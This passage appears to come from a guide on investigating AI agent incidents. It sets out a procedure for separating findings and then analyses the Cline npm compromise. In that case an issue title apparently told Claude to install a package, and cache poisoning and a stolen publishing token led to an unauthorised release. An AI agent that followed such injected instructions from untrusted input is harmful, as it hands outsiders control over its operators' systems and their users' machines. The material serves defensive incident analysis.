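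An investigator needs the most complete records to conclude that an incident involved no attacker, because that conclusion depends on finding no sign of an attack. Without the full prompts, the investigator can report only that no evidence of an attack has been found.

### A procedure that keeps the findings separate

1. Copy the logs, prompts, approval records and installed files before anyone cleans up or a retention period ends.
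2. State the harm, and identify the first action that produced it. If there were several harms, treat each one separately.
3. Trace back from that action to the entry point. Record who wrote the hostile text or code and which channel carried it as two separate facts.
4. Record whose rule the agent broke: the maker's, the operator's or the user's. If the model made no wrong decision, record that.
5. List each missing control that would have prevented the harm, such as a narrower permission, an approval step or a corrected line of code.
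6. Look for evidence that would refute the leading explanation. If the records cannot decide, compare repeated runs with a matched control.
7. Assign the labels last and note any gaps in the evidence. Have a second analyst label the incident independently.

Analysts can use findings recorded this way under either definition of prompt injection. If a catalogue allows only one cause, they can apply that catalogue's rule at the end and keep the other findings.

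### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes the flaw and the attempts to report it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack from public records. Together, the three accounts suggest the following sequence.

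1. On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automated workflow in which Claude sorted new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.
2. The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt. On 28 January, an account called "glthub-actions" opened an issue whose title told Claude to install a package before continuing. The package's installation script would download and run another program.
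3. The workflow shared a build cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine files, then put altered files in their place.
4. The nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code, with access to Cline's publishing tokens.
5. Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January and received no substantive reply, so made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token.
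6. On 17 February, someone used the token that remained active to publish version 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The second step is well documented. The issue's title changed to "user error" about five minutes after the issue appeared, and the issue has since been deleted. Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The issue predates Khan's public disclosure, so the attacker could not have learned of the flaw from that disclosure. Bargury thinks the attacker copied the method from a test version of the project that Khan had left public.

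The link between the issue and the stolen token is less certain. Khan found that nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in ways typical of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan published. But Khan describes the issue workflow only as the most obvious way in, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title but does not state that this attacker did it.

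Khan also tested the attack on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the command in every attempt. That is strong evidence that the workflow was easy to exploit, but not that Claude followed the instruction in the title on 28 January. The log of Claude's session would show whether it did, but none of the three accounts includes it. If logs were kept for 30 days, a copy of this one would have been available until 27 February, ten days after the unauthorised release.

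Applied to Cline, the procedure gives these findings.

| Item | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Cline lost control of a publishing token, and users received a program they had not asked for | Strong: someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| Entry point | The issue's title | Probable: the archived title and the nightly failures fit, but the session log is missing |
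| Author and channel | An outsider, through a public issue | Strong for the attempted injection |
| Broken rule | The operator's instruction to sort issues | Depends on whether Claude ran the command |
| Missing controls | No limit on shell commands, no separation of the caches, and no effective revocation of the token | Strong: Cline confirms all three |

The best labels for the theft are over-permission and probable indirect prompt injection. Jailbreak does not fit because installing a package does not break any of the model maker's general safety rules.

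An investigator could easily have missed the excess permission, because the workflow's GitHub token could only read the code and write to issues. But Claude also had a shell, and any workflow in the project could write to the cache. Cline told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval, but this was a partial safeguard at best, because the nightly job's npm token could publish to the same package.

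The two harms also have different causes. Removing Claude's shell access in December would probably have prevented the theft. Revoking the right token on 9 February would have been too late to stop the theft, but it would have prevented the release on 17 February. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all of them. It now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

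### Why the maintainers and the users would name different causes

The useful finding for Cline's maintainers is that an outsider could direct an agent that had too much access. Rizwan compares giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input to giving every GitHub user a shell. Cline removed the workflow, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to its build and source commit.

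A company whose developer installed version 2.3.0 would see a different incident, because npm ran the installation script automatically and the harm did not require any decision by a model. Cline compared hashes and found that the main program was identical to the previous release. The only change was in `package.json`, which describes the package and its installation scripts, so a company that checked only the main program's hash would have missed it.

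OSV's public record of the release, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), classifies it as embedded malicious code (CWE-506), although OpenClaw itself is legitimate software. The record mentions the compromised token but not prompt injection. From the company's side, supply-chain compromise is the right label, because the company could pin versions, block installation scripts or wait a few days before installing new releases, but could not control how Cline sorted its issues.

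GitHub's engineers might name another condition, a change in when GitHub removes old cache files. In November 2025, GitHub began removing them as soon as a project exceeded its 10 GB limit, instead of once a day. Khan argues that this made cache poisoning much easier.

These findings are compatible because each party describes the part of the sequence it could have changed. Even the entry point depends on whose system is being investigated. Cline's was probably an issue title, and the company's was an npm package. A catalogue that records one cause per incident would need to specify whose incident each entry describes.
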